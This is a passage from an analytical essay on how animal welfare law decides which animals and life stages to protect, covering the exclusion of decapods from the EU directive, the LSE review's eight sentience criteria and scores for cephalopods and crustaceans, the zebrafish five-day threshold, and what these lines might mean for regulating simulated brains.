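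The cephalopod line was also practical. Inspectors can recognise a squid, but they would need some zoology to tell which crustaceans belong to Brachyura and Astacidea. The field was also small enough to regulate without much disruption. Smith and colleagues found 370 papers, about 55 a year, published between January 2005 and September 2011 that reported work the directive would probably cover and had a corresponding author in the European Union. Cephalopod researchers met in Naples in 2011 to discuss the new law, and the meeting led to practical advice on how to comply with it. A longer list might have met more resistance from scientists, and a better rule would not have protected octopuses if it had never passed.

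### The case against

Scientists and companies could lobby over the directive, and governments could bargain over it, but crabs depended on people to speak for them. A negotiated line is therefore likely to favour those who would bear the cost of a stricter one. Lawmakers could have responded to worries about cost without excluding decapods. The Animal Procedures Committee had suggested regulating the care and use of invertebrates without making laboratories submit statistics on them, as Britain already did for foetuses. This would have kept the protection while removing some of the paperwork.

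A bigger problem is that the directive's line looks like a scientific finding. The drafting history shows that crabs were not left out for lack of evidence, but someone who reads that cephalopods were included because of evidence will naturally assume they were. A regulator who copied the line into a rule on simulated brains and exempted an emulated crab would be relying on a bargain from 2010 whose reasons nobody stated in the official texts. Such bargains can also last a long time. In 2014, Fiorito and colleagues thought legislators would probably revisit the exclusion of decapods, but the directive still leaves them out.

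Any rule on simulated brains will involve negotiation too, and the easiest rules to agree on will be those that affect nobody. A ban on emulating chimpanzees would meet little opposition today because nobody is close to doing it, but a licence for fly simulations would affect laboratories and hundreds of hobbyists, who would have good reason to object. The British octopus rule is a warning that a regulator could adopt several such bans and never have to enforce one.

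But acting early also has an advantage, because laboratories may accept a rule that triggers precautions for mouse emulations more readily now than after they have spent years building the emulations. The regulator could keep the bargaining visible by publishing two lists, with a reason for every difference: the systems that her scientific advisers think deserve precautions and the systems that the rule covers. If the European Union had done this in 2010, it would have had to explain in writing why it left out crabs and lobsters when its advisers had included them.

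## How the decapod line was set

Britain reconsidered how the law should treat crabs and lobsters after it left the European Union. The government had promised a new law recognising that animals are sentient, and had to decide which animals to include. Its Bill initially covered only vertebrates. Defra, the environment department, commissioned a review of cephalopods and decapods, two groups of invertebrates whose place in welfare law was under debate, from a team led by Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at LSE.

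The five authors included specialists in animal welfare and cephalopod behaviour. Birch and colleagues drew on more than 300 studies and went back to the original experiments instead of relying on earlier reviews. They also asked outsiders for evidence and heard from both fishing federations and animal charities.

They started from Smith and Boyd's seven signs of pain, which they found too narrow in one respect and too easy to satisfy in others. Smith and Boyd had looked for opioid receptors, but an invertebrate might dampen pain with some other chemical. Smith and Boyd had also counted an animal's unwillingness to repeat a painful experience, but that can come from sensitisation, in which an animal that has been hurt reacts more strongly the next time. Jellyfish and sea anemones become sensitised even though they have no central nervous system.

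### The eight criteria

The replacement list has four criteria about the nervous system and four about behaviour. The same five people explained more of their reasoning in a later manuscript, *Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs* (Schnell, Browning and colleagues).

1. Nociceptors. The animal has receptors that respond to harmful stimuli. As on Smith and Boyd's list, these prove little by themselves.
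2. Integrative brain regions. Parts of the animal's brain combine information from different senses. Most researchers agree that sentience in mammals depends on regions of this kind, though they disagree about which ones.
3. Connections between the two. Signals from the nociceptors reach the integrative regions. This matters because harm can produce a reaction without the brain. An octopus's severed arm still pulls away from a pinch.
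4. Effects of drugs and natural chemicals. Painkillers, anaesthetics, anti-anxiety drugs or the body's own chemicals change the animal's response to harm, in a way that fits the idea that they ease a bad feeling.
5. Trade-offs. The animal weighs harm against reward, for example by putting up with more of the first to keep more of the second. A reflex can't do this. The animal seems to need some common scale on which to compare the two, and unpleasant feelings could be part of that scale.
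6. Flexible self-protection. The animal tends, guards or rubs the place where it is hurt, which suggests that its brain registers where the injury is. When researchers injected an irritant into one claw of a shore crab, it rubbed that claw with the other one. It also put the uninjured claw to the ground about four times as often when walking.
7. Associative learning. The animal learns that a harmless signal goes with harm, or learns a new way to avoid harm. Sensitisation doesn't count, and neither does getting used to something.
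8. Valuing pain relief. An injured animal learns to give itself a painkiller, comes to prefer a place where it can get one, or puts the drug ahead of other needs such as food. Birch and colleagues found this the most convincing criterion taken alone.

Laboratory rats meet all eight criteria, while jellyfish and sea anemones don't convincingly meet any. Birch and colleagues took this as a sign that the list was neither impossibly strict nor too lax.

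### Confidence levels and grades

The team rated how confident they were that each group of animals met each criterion. "Very high" confidence left no room for reasonable doubt. "High" meant that the evidence had convinced them, but reasonable doubt was still possible. "Medium" meant that they had concerns about the evidence's reliability. "Low" meant that there was little evidence either way, not that the animals probably failed the criterion.

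These ratings express confidence that the animal meets the criterion, not that it feels something. A scientist can be certain that a crab's brain combines sight with touch and still have no idea whether the crab feels anything.

The team then counted the criteria that a group met with high or very high confidence, and turned the count into a grade.

| Criteria met | Evidence of sentience | Advice to lawmakers |
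|---|---|---|
| 7–8 | very strong | protection clearly merited |
| 5–6 | strong | treat as sentient in welfare law |
| 3–4 | substantial | protection may be reasonable, for example if close relatives have stronger evidence |
| 2 | some | do not rule sentience out |
| 0–1 | unknown or unlikely | unknown if nobody has looked, unlikely if good studies found nothing |

Birch and colleagues called this a rule of thumb. They could have given the more convincing criteria extra points, but decided that any particular number would be arbitrary.

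### Hermit crabs and electric shocks

Hermit crabs live in empty snail shells and prefer some kinds to others. Mirjam Appel and Robert Elwood, at Queen's University Belfast, used this preference to test whether the crabs trade off avoiding shocks against keeping a good shell. They fitted wires inside shells and gave the crabs shocks of increasing voltage until they left. Crabs that make this trade-off should tolerate a higher voltage before leaving a shell they prefer, whereas a reflex should make them leave at the same voltage in any shell.

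On average, the crabs left the better shells (from periwinkles) at 17.7 volts and the worse ones (from top shells) at 15.0 volts. In a second experiment, the researchers kept the shock at 8 volts, and 8 of 22 crabs (36 per cent) left the worse shells, while 4 of 33 (12 per cent) left the better ones.

Both results were in the predicted direction, but Birch and colleagues found them shaky. If shell quality made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the first one, in the same direction, about 4.7 per cent of the time, just under the usual limit of 5 per cent. Most researchers would also count gaps in the opposite direction, which raises the figure to 9.3 per cent, over the limit. The second experiment also passed only narrowly. Elwood himself, with his colleague Magee, later pointed out that the two kinds of shell have different shapes, so the wires may have pressed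 closer to the crab in the worse shells and given it a stronger shock.

Another experiment by Magee and Elwood, using smells, gave mixed evidence of a trade-off. Crabs were much more likely to stay in their shells, even at 25 volts, when the water smelled of a predator. This could be a trade-off, since a crab without a shell is easy to eat. But a strong smell of mussels, which are food, had the same effect, and the predator's smell didn't change the average voltage at which crabs left. The team settled on medium confidence, so trade-offs did not count towards the hermit crabs' total.

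They were more impressed by an experiment on anxiety in which Fossat and colleagues put 267 crayfish in a maze with light and dark arms. Crayfish stressed by an electric field avoided the light arms and had more serotonin in their brains. Injections of serotonin made unstressed crayfish avoid the light too, and a common anti-anxiety drug made the stressed ones willing to explore it again. This helped to give crayfish a very high rating for the effects of drugs, but not for trade-offs, because stress might simply make a crayfish more sensitive to light. Similarly, the roundworm *C. elegans* tolerates threats better when it is hungry because hunger dampens its ability to detect them, so it doesn't have to weigh the threat against its need for food.

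### The scores

| Group | Criteria met | Which ones | Grade under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | 7 | all except trade-offs | very strong |
| True crabs | 5 | nociceptors, integrative regions, drug effects, self-protection, learning | strong |
| Cuttlefish | 4 | nociceptors, integrative regions, connections, learning | substantial |
| Squid | 4 | nociceptors, integrative regions, connections, learning | substantial |
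| Hermit crabs and relatives | 3 | nociceptors, integrative regions, self-protection | substantial |
| Clawed lobsters and crayfish | 3 | nociceptors, integrative regions, drug effects | substantial |
| Spiny lobsters | 2 | nociceptors, integrative regions | some |
| Caridean shrimps | 2 | nociceptors, integrative regions | some |
| Penaeid shrimps, including king prawns | 1 | nociceptors | unknown |
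| Nautiluses | 1 | nociceptors | unknown |

In their conclusions, Birch and colleagues describe the evidence for caridean shrimps as "substantial", which is one grade higher than their own rule allows.

The lobster's score is also weaker than it looks. Lobsters and crayfish did not reach high confidence on any of the four behavioural criteria, and nobody had conclusively recorded a nociceptor in any decapod. The team gave a high rating for nociceptors because insects, which are related to crustaceans, have them, and because crabs, lobsters and crayfish have some of the same molecular sensors that detect harm in other animals. Nobody had looked for nociceptors in nautiluses, so the team inferred them from other molluscs. King prawns and nautiluses therefore got their only point from studies of other animals.

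Birch and colleagues did not conclude with high confidence that any group failed a criterion. Groups fell short only because the evidence was thin. They admitted that this might look surprising and explained that Defra had picked animals that already seemed likely candidates for sentience. If they had reviewed jellyfish, they might well have found clear failures.

### Protecting a whole group

Birch and colleagues recommended that welfare law treat every cephalopod and every decapod as sentient, including the nautilus and the king prawn. They advised against using the table to protect only octopuses and true crabs.

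Like EFSA's panel, the team reasoned by analogy from well-studied species to their relatives. Much of the evidence for sentience in mammals comes from the laboratory rat, and the law accepts it for mammals that nobody has tested. Consistency requires accepting evidence from a well-studied crab for untested decapods too. If the team had graded every decapod species separately, it would have graded nearly all of them "unknown".

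The scores also partly reflect where laboratories are and which animals they can keep alive. Researchers study shore crabs more than king prawns for reasons unrelated to how likely either is to suffer. A law that followed the scores closely would permanently favor the animals that happened to be studied more, and few people could tell which crustaceans it covered. Birch and colleagues considered a Swiss category, the decapods that mainly walk rather than swim, but it would leave out caridean shrimps, for which the evidence is as good as for spiny lobsters.

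The comparison with rats is imperfect because all mammals have a neocortex with the same six layers, whereas the team reported "enormous variation in brain structure" among crustaceans. Crabs combine information from their senses mainly in one part of the brain, and lobsters and crayfish mainly in another. The team had low confidence that king prawns have such brain regions at all. Generalizing from shore crabs to king prawns is therefore a bigger leap than generalizing from rats to bats. But legislators also generalize broadly among vertebrates, since the law that protects rats also protects fish, which have no neocortex.

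Birch and colleagues accepted that such generalising has to stay "within reason", but they did not define the limit. They extended protection from octopuses to nautiluses but not to snails, which are also molluscs. A taxon is a convenient place to stop, but the evidence alone didn't determine which taxon to choose.

### From the report to the Act

The government accepted the wider scope on 19 November 2021, as LSE's *Octopuses, crabs and lobsters to be recognised as sentient beings* (2021) announced. Lord Benyon's amendment of the same date, in the UK Parliament's *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Bill [HL]* (2021), added "any cephalopod mollusc" and "any decapod crustacean" to the definition of an animal. The word "any" covers each group as a whole, as the team had advised. The Bill became law in 2022.

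Scientific advice had not been enough to get decapods into the European directive. In Britain, dozens of animal organisations had also campaigned for a law recognising animal sentience, and this law, which binds only ministers, imposed little burden.

Birch and colleagues had made two recommendations that were more demanding. They wanted cephalopods and decapods to count as animals under the Animal Welfare Act 2006, which deals with cruelty and care, and decapods to be covered by the 1986 Act on experiments. The government has done neither. The 2006 Act lets ministers add invertebrates only if scientific evidence satisfies them that the animals "are capable of experiencing pain or suffering". The team advised Defra to treat that test as met, even though they said that nobody could prove invertebrate sentience beyond reasonable doubt. Their advice assumes that strong evidence short of proof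 can satisfy a minister. That is a fair reading of the Act, but its wording also allows a minister to wait.

### The 2026 reassessment

The team has since reassessed the cephalopods. The published paper, *Sentience in cephalopod molluscs* (2026), gives different scores from both the 2021 report and the manuscript by Schnell and colleagues.

| Group | 2021 report | Manuscript | Published paper, 2026 |
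|---|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Cuttlefish | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Squid | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Nautiluses | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The rating of the evidence for octopuses fell from "very strong" to "strong", and the rating for cuttlefish rose from "substantial" to "strong". The published paper rates the evidence for squid as "substantial", though true crabs had received a "strong" rating in 2021 for meeting five criteria.

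In the manuscript, the team had already tightened the learning criterion, so that the simplest kind of learning no longer counts, and redefined the confidence levels. "High" now requires high-quality evidence that clearly outweighs anything against it, and a separate label, "no research found", marks questions that nobody has studied. Neither change explains the new scores by itself, because the manuscript included both and still had the old totals.

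New experiments may explain part of the rise for cuttlefish. For example, *Impact of Lidocaine on Pain-Related Grooming in Cuttlefish* is about a local anaesthetic and grooming, which are relevant to two criteria cuttlefish had missed in 2021, drug effects and self-protection. But the manuscript was supposed to cover all the evidence up to 2024, and it still listed cuttlefish as meeting four criteria. So some of the change between the manuscript and the published paper probably came from the authors changing their minds about experiments they already knew.

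The number of criteria a group meets can shift by one or two without any change in the animals. If a law had protected only groups that met at least seven criteria, octopuses would have qualified in 2021 and lost their protection in 2026. With a cut-off of five, cuttlefish and squid would have gained protection over the same period. The Sentience Act avoided this problem by naming whole groups, and none of the new scores gives a reason to remove one. The judgement that octopuses, cuttlefish and squid deserve precautions has been steady, although their ranking has changed. The same five people made all three assessments, however, so a different team's scores might differ from theirs by more than their own scores changed.

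### Arguments over the criteria

The team published its review, *Sentience in decapod crustaceans* (Crump, Browning and colleagues, 2022), in *Animal Sentience*, a journal that invites other researchers to comment. The review drew 29 commentaries within the year, and the team answered them in *Animal sentience research* (Crump, Browning and colleagues, 2022).

Marian Dawkins, who studies animal behaviour, pointed out that people do many complicated things without being aware of them, so animals that meet the criteria might be "like us when we are in unconscious mode". Crump and colleagues replied that they had found no evidence of people unconsciously weighing injury against reward, tending a wound flexibly, managing the harder kinds of learning or seeking out pain relief in sophisticated ways. They therefore wouldn't expect animals permanently in that mode to do these things either.

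This is a good reply for octopuses and true crabs, which meet several of the behavioural criteria. It is much weaker for lobsters, because the three criteria they meet concern nociceptors, integrative regions and the effects of drugs. If Dawkins's argument is right, the case for lobsters rests mainly on their being related to crabs.

The philosopher Patrick Butlin, along with Brian Key and Deborah Brown, raised the related worry that even if people need awareness to do something, another species might have evolved a way to do it without awareness. Crump and colleagues accepted that this is plausible for any single ability but thought it less likely for the entire set, because an unfeeling animal would need an unconscious way to do everything in it. It is hard to say how much less likely, since a single unconscious system for dealing with injury might produce several of the behaviours together.

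Butlin suggested a better test. People seem to need awareness to learn that one event predicts another when there is a gap between them. Researchers could check whether an animal that can learn this loses the ability when it is distracted, or when they disguise the signal so that a person wouldn't consciously notice it. If it does, the animal shows the same difference between aware and unaware processing that we do. Crump and colleagues agreed that this would be compelling evidence. But researchers have only just begun such experiments on invertebrates, and the government needed an answer based on existing studies.

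Several commentators objected that the original learning criterion counted simple conditioning in which a signal and a shock overlap in time, which people can probably learn unconsciously. The team accepted the objection and proposed the stricter wording that later appeared in the cephalopod manuscript, but said the change would not affect its assessment of decapods.

#### The worm with three points

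Elizabeth Irvine, another philosopher, applied the grading rule to *C. elegans*. By her count the worm meets three criteria, which qualifies as "substantial evidence" of sentience, the same grade a lobster gets. She thought the worm was unlikely to be sentient because it fails other criteria, and concluded that the criteria don't distinguish pain from nociception. Kristin Andrews considered the same animal and concluded instead that worms may be sentient.

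Crump and colleagues answered that the grades are only a default, that anyone may depart from them with a reason, and that Irvine had given one. That is reasonable for scientists advising a minister, because they can discuss a difficult case for as long as they like. It would work badly in a licensing office, where an inspector needs to know whether three points are enough. If people could set the rule aside whenever the result looked odd, she would have to decide that herself.

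The worm's score also shows that the criteria overlap, so three points can be weaker evidence than three independent findings. An animal can't have connections between its nociceptors and its integrative regions unless it has both, so the third criterion partly repeats the first two. Commentators including the neurobiologist Edgar Walters added that any animal with nociception will also have chemicals that dampen it, which makes drug effects easy to find. Opiates alter the worm's responses to harm too.

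Some commentators wanted to give the better criteria more weight. Crump and colleagues didn't object in principle, but the commentators disagreed about which criteria were better. One favoured the organisation of the nervous system, while others favoured flexible behaviour, learning or the preference for painkillers. A regulator could still choose weights, provided she admitted that they were her choice.

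#### Thin and conflicting evidence

Some animals have been studied more than others, so the scores are a poor guide to which animals feel more. The team argues that a low score usually means nobody has looked for the evidence, which is why the Act protects whole groups. But the gaps in the research should also make people cautious about the absence of failures in the table. Crump and colleagues conceded that journals may be less willing to publish negative results. If researchers tested prawns for wound-tending, found none and didn't publish the results, the table would show a gap where it should show a failure.

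Some results have also not held up when other researchers repeated the experiments. One group found that prawns groomed and rubbed an antenna after researchers put acid or alkali on it. Another group tried this with two other kinds of shrimp and with crayfish, and saw no such behaviour. In an experiment in Buenos Aires, morphine made crabs defend themselves less against electric shocks, with no sign that it impaired their movement. In one in Belfast, morphine left shore crabs limp, which suggests that the drug had weakened them rather than relieved any pain. Magee and Elwood trained shore crabs to associate one of two shelters with shocks and then let them choose. Of the 66 crabs, 36 picked the safe shelter, a result that could easily be due to chance.

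Birch and colleagues reported and weighed all of these results. They gave shrimps only medium confidence for both drug effects and self-protection. True crabs kept their point for learning despite the shelter experiment, because the task was difficult and earlier experiments in Buenos Aires had used better controls. In those experiments, one group of crabs received shocks in a lit chamber while a matched group received the same shocks in the dark. A day later, the first group took longer than the second to enter the light, so the shocks alone can't explain the difference.

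The very high confidence rating for drug effects in true crabs seems generous, given the problems with the morphine evidence. Birch and colleagues could justify it because the criterion is weak, requiring only that the effects be "consistent with" easing a bad feeling, and because they also had evidence about other chemicals, such as serotonin.

#### Brains without the right circuits

Brian Key rejects the approach more thoroughly. He has argued that fish don't feel pain, and he and Deborah Brown have made a similar case about cephalopods. According to an editorial, *Sentience, Pain, and Anesthesia in Advanced Invertebrates*, they set out the connections they think a brain needs to be aware of pain, found that the human brain has them and concluded that the cephalopod brain does not. On this view, no amount of clever behaviour would show that an octopus suffers. In their 2022 commentary,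 Key and Brown proposed adding a criterion for "observer networks". Crump and colleagues replied that nobody had looked for these in invertebrates, so the criterion couldn't help sort the existing evidence.

That reply explains why the team left the criterion out, but it doesn't show that Key and Brown are wrong. The LSE report answers them more directly by pointing out that octopuses can see even though their eyes are built very differently from ours. Feeling might likewise have more than one mechanism.

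The comparison with eyes is helpful but incomplete. We know that octopuses see because we can test their sight through their behaviour, but Key disputes that behaviour can reveal feeling. Still, he needs to show that the human arrangement is the only one that works, and he can't do that by describing the human brain. A legislator who accepted his argument would also have to reconsider protecting fish, which British law has covered in experiments for as long as it has covered mice.

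## Lines drawn by life stage

A life-stage line is the point in an animal's development at which a law begins to protect it. For fish, that point comes after fertilisation. A scientist in Lyon needs a project authorisation to put a six-day-old zebrafish in a harmful chemical and kill it that evening, but she doesn't need one to do the same to a four-day-old. A regulator of simulated brains might want a life-stage line too, because technicians can scan a brain at any age.

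### The stages in law

The directive's opening chapter, *General Provisions*, sets the European life stages. The 1986 Act sets the British ones in its section *Protected animals* (2013).

| Group | EU directive | UK 1986 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Mammals | last third of normal development | last third of gestation |
| Birds and reptiles | no stage given for young in the egg | last third of incubation |
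| Fish and amphibians | once larvae feed independently | once they can feed independently |
| Cephalopods | "live cephalopods", no stage given | from hatching, because the Act excludes embryos |

A hen's egg takes about 21 days to hatch, so British law protects the chick from day 14. The UK Parliament originally set the line at half of gestation or incubation, and the later line has applied since January 2013. New Zealand still uses the last half, according to Campbell, Mellor and Sandøe (2014), in *How should the welfare of fetal and neurologically immature postnatal animals be protected?*

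The directive also covers animals that haven't yet reached the line if scientists will let them live past it and the earlier work is likely to make them suffer afterwards. For example, a team that injects newly fertilised zebrafish eggs with a substance that will painfully deform the spine needs authorisation if it raises the fish, but not if it kills them on day four.

### The evidence for the last third

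In recital 9 of the directive, the European Union cites scientific evidence that mammal foetuses in the last third of development are "at an increased risk" of pain, suffering and distress, which may also harm their later development. The advice came from a 2005 EFSA opinion. Campbell and colleagues report that EFSA's panel put the start of the risk at the last third of development for mammals and at independent feeding for fish, amphibians, cephalopods and decapods. For birds that hatch well developed, such as chickens, it chose the last days before hatching. EFSA added that protection could start earlier if scientists proved that foetuses suffer earlier.

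For mammals, however, the opinion's own summary stated that, on the weight of evidence, "consciousness does not occur in the foetus until it is delivered" and breathes air. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, complained in 2006 that this implied no clear reason to protect foetuses, and that the panel should have said so. Kirkwood (2006), in *Royal Society comments on European Food Safety Authority Report*, replied more generally that no scientific test for sentience exists, so any such line is a matter of judgement.

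The case that foetuses are unconscious rests largely on recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Mellor, Diesch and Johnson (2010), in *When do Mammalian Young Become Sentient?*, divide the development of this activity into six stages, from electrical silence to cycles of sleep and waking. They argue that consciousness is impossible before the fifth stage, when two distinct kinds of sleep appear and the cortex becomes connected to the structures beneath it. Lambs, calves and piglets reach this stage 75 to 80 per cent of the way through pregnancy. Even then they stay unconscious until birth, because adenosine, steroids with anaesthetic effects and other influences in the womb keep the brain in a sleep-like state. Rats and mice are born less mature and reach the fifth stage only 10 to 12 days after birth. A tammar wallaby probably isn't conscious until it is four or five months old.

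If this is right, the last third is a fair estimate of when a lamb develops the necessary connections, but it is more than two weeks too early for a mouse. One fraction for all mammals is easy to apply, and it errs on the side of protection.

Other scientists doubt that consciousness needs the cortex. Campbell and colleagues, who include Mellor, therefore want regulators to consider that foetuses and very immature newborns might feel crude discomfort produced lower in the brain. When EFSA returned to the subject in 2017, it asked experts for probabilities. In *Animal welfare aspects in respect of the slaughter or killing of pregnant livestock animals*, More, Bicout and colleagues (2017) put the chance that late livestock foetuses have the structures needed for pain at 90 to 100 per cent, but they thought it 66 to 99 per cent likely that the foetuses are not conscious. The remaining 1 to 33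 per cent chance that they are conscious is a reasonable basis for precaution, but only weak support for claiming that foetuses suffer.

### The zebrafish's fifth day

The directive doesn't say at what age a fish larva feeds independently. A young zebrafish lives on yolk from its egg while its gut and swimming muscles develop, and national authorities disagreed about when this period ends. In *Zebrafish embryos as an alternative to animal experiments* (2012), Strähle and colleagues tried to settle this by examining the digestive tract, swim bladder, swimming, food intake and remaining yolk. By 120 hours after fertilisation, the yolk is running out and most larvae have become able to hunt. Strähle and colleagues concluded that protection should start at that age. They counted from fertilisation because hatching is spread over a long period and its timing varies with temperature and crowding.

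British guidance, *Use of Standard Genetically Altered (GA) zebrafish (Danio rerio) breeding protocols*, also uses five days for fish kept at 28°C. The European Commission then wrote this age into the rules for official statistics in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2020/569* (2020). Laboratories must report fish from the stage when the gut is open from end to end and the fish would normally take food, which the decision sets at five days for zebrafish at about 28°C. Biologists had argued for this number, but the Commission fixed it only for counting animals. Norecopa, a Norwegian centre for alternatives to animal experiments, still describes day five as common practice and not as part of the law.

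Laboratories plan their work around this line. In a standard toxicity test, technicians expose zebrafish embryos to a chemical and stop at 96 hours. The Commission's Joint Research Centre explains that the test falls outside the directive because the embryos don't yet feed. Scientists can present such work as a replacement for animal experiments. If they continue past day five, the licensing rules apply and the fish appear in the annual statistics.

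The exemption has drawbacks for the larvae. Mocho, Lang and colleagues, in *A Multi-Site Assessment of Anesthetic Overdose, Hypothermic Shock, and Electrical Stunning*, found that methods of killing larvae under five days old are poorly described in the literature, most likely because many countries don't protect larvae that young. The usual method, an overdose of anaesthetic, is unreliable at this age. Ramos, Balasch and Tort (2021), in *About Welfare and Stress in the Early Stages of Fish*, explain that larvae take in oxygen through the skin until day 14, which makes them resistant to most anaesthetics.

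The European Animal Research Association (EARA), a group that promotes animal research, reports that the Commission suggested lowering the threshold from 120 hours to 72. According to EARA, this would have brought millions more larvae under the rules, and the Commission dropped the idea after the association and the European Zebrafish Society called its scientific assumptions "factually incorrect". The American rules for publicly funded research start at an earlier age than the European ones. The University of Wisconsin–Madison tells its staff that these rules require scientists to describe any use of zebrafish more than three days old and to count the fish from day four.

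These disagreements are mostly about when a larva can eat, but a larva might feel pain before then. *Impact of stress, fear and anxiety on the nociceptive responses of larval zebrafish* (Lopez-Luna, Al-Jubouri and colleagues, 2017) describes experiments on five-day-old larvae, which the researchers considered unprotected because they put the legal line at day six. They filmed groups of 25 larvae before and after adding weak acetic acid to the water. The acid made the larvae less active, but not if the water also contained lidocaine, a local anaesthetic. The acid also had no detectable effect on larvae that had just spent a minute out of water, or on larvae exposed to a chemical that injured fish release. Stress dampens responses to harm in adult fish and mammals too.

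The results are good evidence that the larvae have nociception and that their nervous systems can reduce it, but they don't establish that the larvae felt anything. They do suggest that any capacity for pain doesn't change abruptly on the day larvae gain legal protection. Lopez-Luna and colleagues wanted to know whether young larvae could replace adults in pain research. Larvae that make good replacements have a stronger claim to protection themselves, as would a very faithful brain emulation.

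Feeding is still a sensible sign for fish. A larva that hunts has to see its prey, chase it and swallow it, so its senses, brain and muscles must have reached a certain maturity. An inspector can also apply the rule by checking the larva's age and the water temperature.

### Simulations that never grow up

In a living fish, the gut, eyes and brain mature together, so the state of one is some evidence about the state of the others. This need not be true in a simulation. A modeller could copy an adult zebrafish's brain without giving it a body, or connect a copy of a three-day-old larva's brain to a virtual body that chases food. A rule based on feeding would then protect the larval brain but not the adult one, even though the adult brain is more likely to be sentient.

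A simulated brain also does not have to develop. If the connections in the model are fixed, a copy of a larva's brain will have the same wiring after it has run for ten years. A regulator who wanted a life-stage line would have to base it on something else.

#### The age of the source animal

The animal's age when technicians preserved its brain is the easiest fact to check, and it has some scientific value. If a newborn rat lacks the connections that consciousness requires, an accurate copy of its brain will lack them too. A regulator could reasonably treat that copy more leniently than a copy of an adult rat's brain. She would want to set the cutoff at the 10 to 12 days after birth suggested by Mellor and colleagues, not at the last third of gestation.

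But age can be a misleading guide for a late foetus. On Mellor's account, a lamb shortly before birth has the wiring for consciousness, but influences in the womb such as adenosine, steroids and warmth keep it unconscious. The lamb's connectome would include the wiring but not these influences. A model built from that connectome without them might simulate the brain of an awake lamb. A rule based on the lamb's age would treat the model as safe, even though the reason for thinking the lamb unconscious would not apply to the model.

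A cut-off would also encourage laboratories to scan animals just before they reach it, much as laboratories now end toxicity tests at 96 hours. This is harmless if the model doesn't change after the scan. But if its makers add neurons, or let its connections change with experience, the source animal's age soon becomes a poor guide to what the model can do.

#### The functions of the simulation

A regulator could instead look at what the simulation does now. Legislators cared about feeding only as a sign of other abilities, so this test would be closer to their reason for drawing the original line. It would also cover a model that had developed past the stage of the animal it was copied from. For a simulated mammal, she might look for the patterns that Mellor and colleagues look for in a lamb, such as distinct kinds of sleep and later cycles of sleep and waking. She wouldn't need electrodes,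 because the computer already calculates every neuron's voltage.

She would have to choose the functions carefully. Moving towards food is too easy, as the Lego robot with a worm's simulated nervous system showed. Brain rhythms are better evidence in a copy of a sheep's brain than in a copy of a fly's, because scientists have linked them to consciousness in mammals. A model without a body might fail every behavioural test because it has no way to act. A model also can't pass a test of functions until they appear, and by then somebody may already have run it thousands of times.

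#### Suffering at a later stage

The directive's rule for early embryos deals with the delay between a procedure and the suffering it causes. Applied to software, it would cover a model that is too simple to need protection now if its makers plan to develop it further and their current work is likely to make the developed model suffer. Suppose a team removes the neurons that dampen harm signals from a crude model of a mouse's brain. The crude model may feel nothing, but if the team plans to add the missing detail next year, the damage will still be there, so the review should happen before the work starts.

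Campbell and colleagues argue that one reason to protect foetuses, even if none can suffer, is that what people do to a foetus can harm the animal it will become. They add that the law could prevent that harm by regulating techniques, without protecting the foetus itself. Likewise, a regulator could require a review of plans to extend a brain model without deciding whether the present version feels anything.

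The trigger should be a planned change to the model, not how long it runs. Unlike a fish embryo, a fixed network doesn't mature with time. Running time matters only if the model can learn or grow, or may already be able to suffer.

Of these substitutes, the rule about later suffering best keeps the original law's purpose, which is to protect animals that can suffer and to prevent earlier harm that would make them suffer later. The rule can't work alone because it needs a line after which suffering counts as "later." That line would have to be based on the simulation's functions, since the source animal's age never changes. Age could still help an official decide which models to look at first.

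Copying poses a problem that did not arise under the directive. Once a scientist kills a zebrafish at 96 hours, nobody can raise it, but if a team publishes its model's files and then deletes the model, anyone who downloaded the files can still extend it. Publishing a model should therefore count as letting it live on for the purposes of this rule.

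## What a species label tells us about a simulated brain

A regulator can check a source animal's species as easily as its age, and the species seems more informative. Hardly anyone doubts that mice can suffer, so the label "mouse" is a good reason to take care with a living animal. The label also seems like a reason to take care with a brain model, but it relies on an inference from related animals that biologists rarely need to spell out and that can fail for software.

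### How relatives serve as evidence

Lawmakers can protect a whole taxon on evidence from a few well-studied members because related species inherit similar nervous systems. Suppose scientists have tested rats thoroughly for signs of pain but have never tested a particular species of bat. Both animals inherited nociceptors, a brainstem and a neocortex from a shared ancestor, in much the same arrangement. If a rat's behaviour after an injury depends on those parts, the bat can probably suffer too. The bat might be an exception, but anyone who thought so would have to explain how its ancestors lost the ability to suffer and kept those parts.

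The inference relies on the fact that animals grow, which is so ordinary that no statute mentions it. A bat embryo develops a brainstem, a heart, hormones and a spinal cord without anyone deciding to include them. If the brainstem fails to form, the bat dies. An inspector who sees a live bat can therefore assume it has many parts that she will never look at.

A simulated brain contains only the parts that somebody put into it. Modellers may leave something out because they couldn't measure it, thought it unimportant, or lacked the computing power to simulate it, and the model runs anyway. A regulator can learn from the label "mouse" where the data came from, but she can't infer from it that the model has a mouse's other features.

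### Parts that a simulated mouse can lack

Zanichelli and colleagues report that, as of September 2025, the largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain was a cubic millimetre of visual cortex. It contains about 120,000 neurons and makes up roughly 0.2 per cent of the brain. A team that simulated it could fairly call the result a model of mouse brain tissue, but the model would have no nociceptors or brainstem. A rule that simply named mice would treat it like a copy of the whole brain.

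Even a "whole brain" model can lack some of the animal's neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues use the term for any model with at least 90 per cent of them, and they don't specify which ones may be missing.

A copy may also lack a body. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that a brain's main function is to keep its body alive, and that emotions and moods come from the brain's best guesses about the body's condition and feel good or bad because things are going well or badly. If he is right, a copied brain with no heartbeat or blood oxygen to regulate may lack whatever makes pain unpleasant, however accurate its wiring. A virtual body wouldn't help much if it had legs but no metabolism.

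Most models also leave out neuromodulators, such as dopamine and serotonin, which change how whole groups of neurons behave. Scientists know of hundreds of these signals but have sensors for only a small fraction of them. A simulated crayfish brain with no serotonin system could not reproduce the results of the anxiety experiment on living crayfish, but it would still be labeled a crayfish brain.

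Learning is easy to lose too. If the modellers keep the connections between neurons fixed, a simulated mouse may never come to fear the place where it was hurt. A simulation can also leave out processes inside neurons. Seth cites work by Chaitanya Chintaluri and Tim Vogels, who found that some neurons apparently fire to clear waste from their own metabolism. A model neuron represented by a single voltage has no metabolism, so it never needs to do this. Nobody knows whether that makes a difference to what an animal feels.

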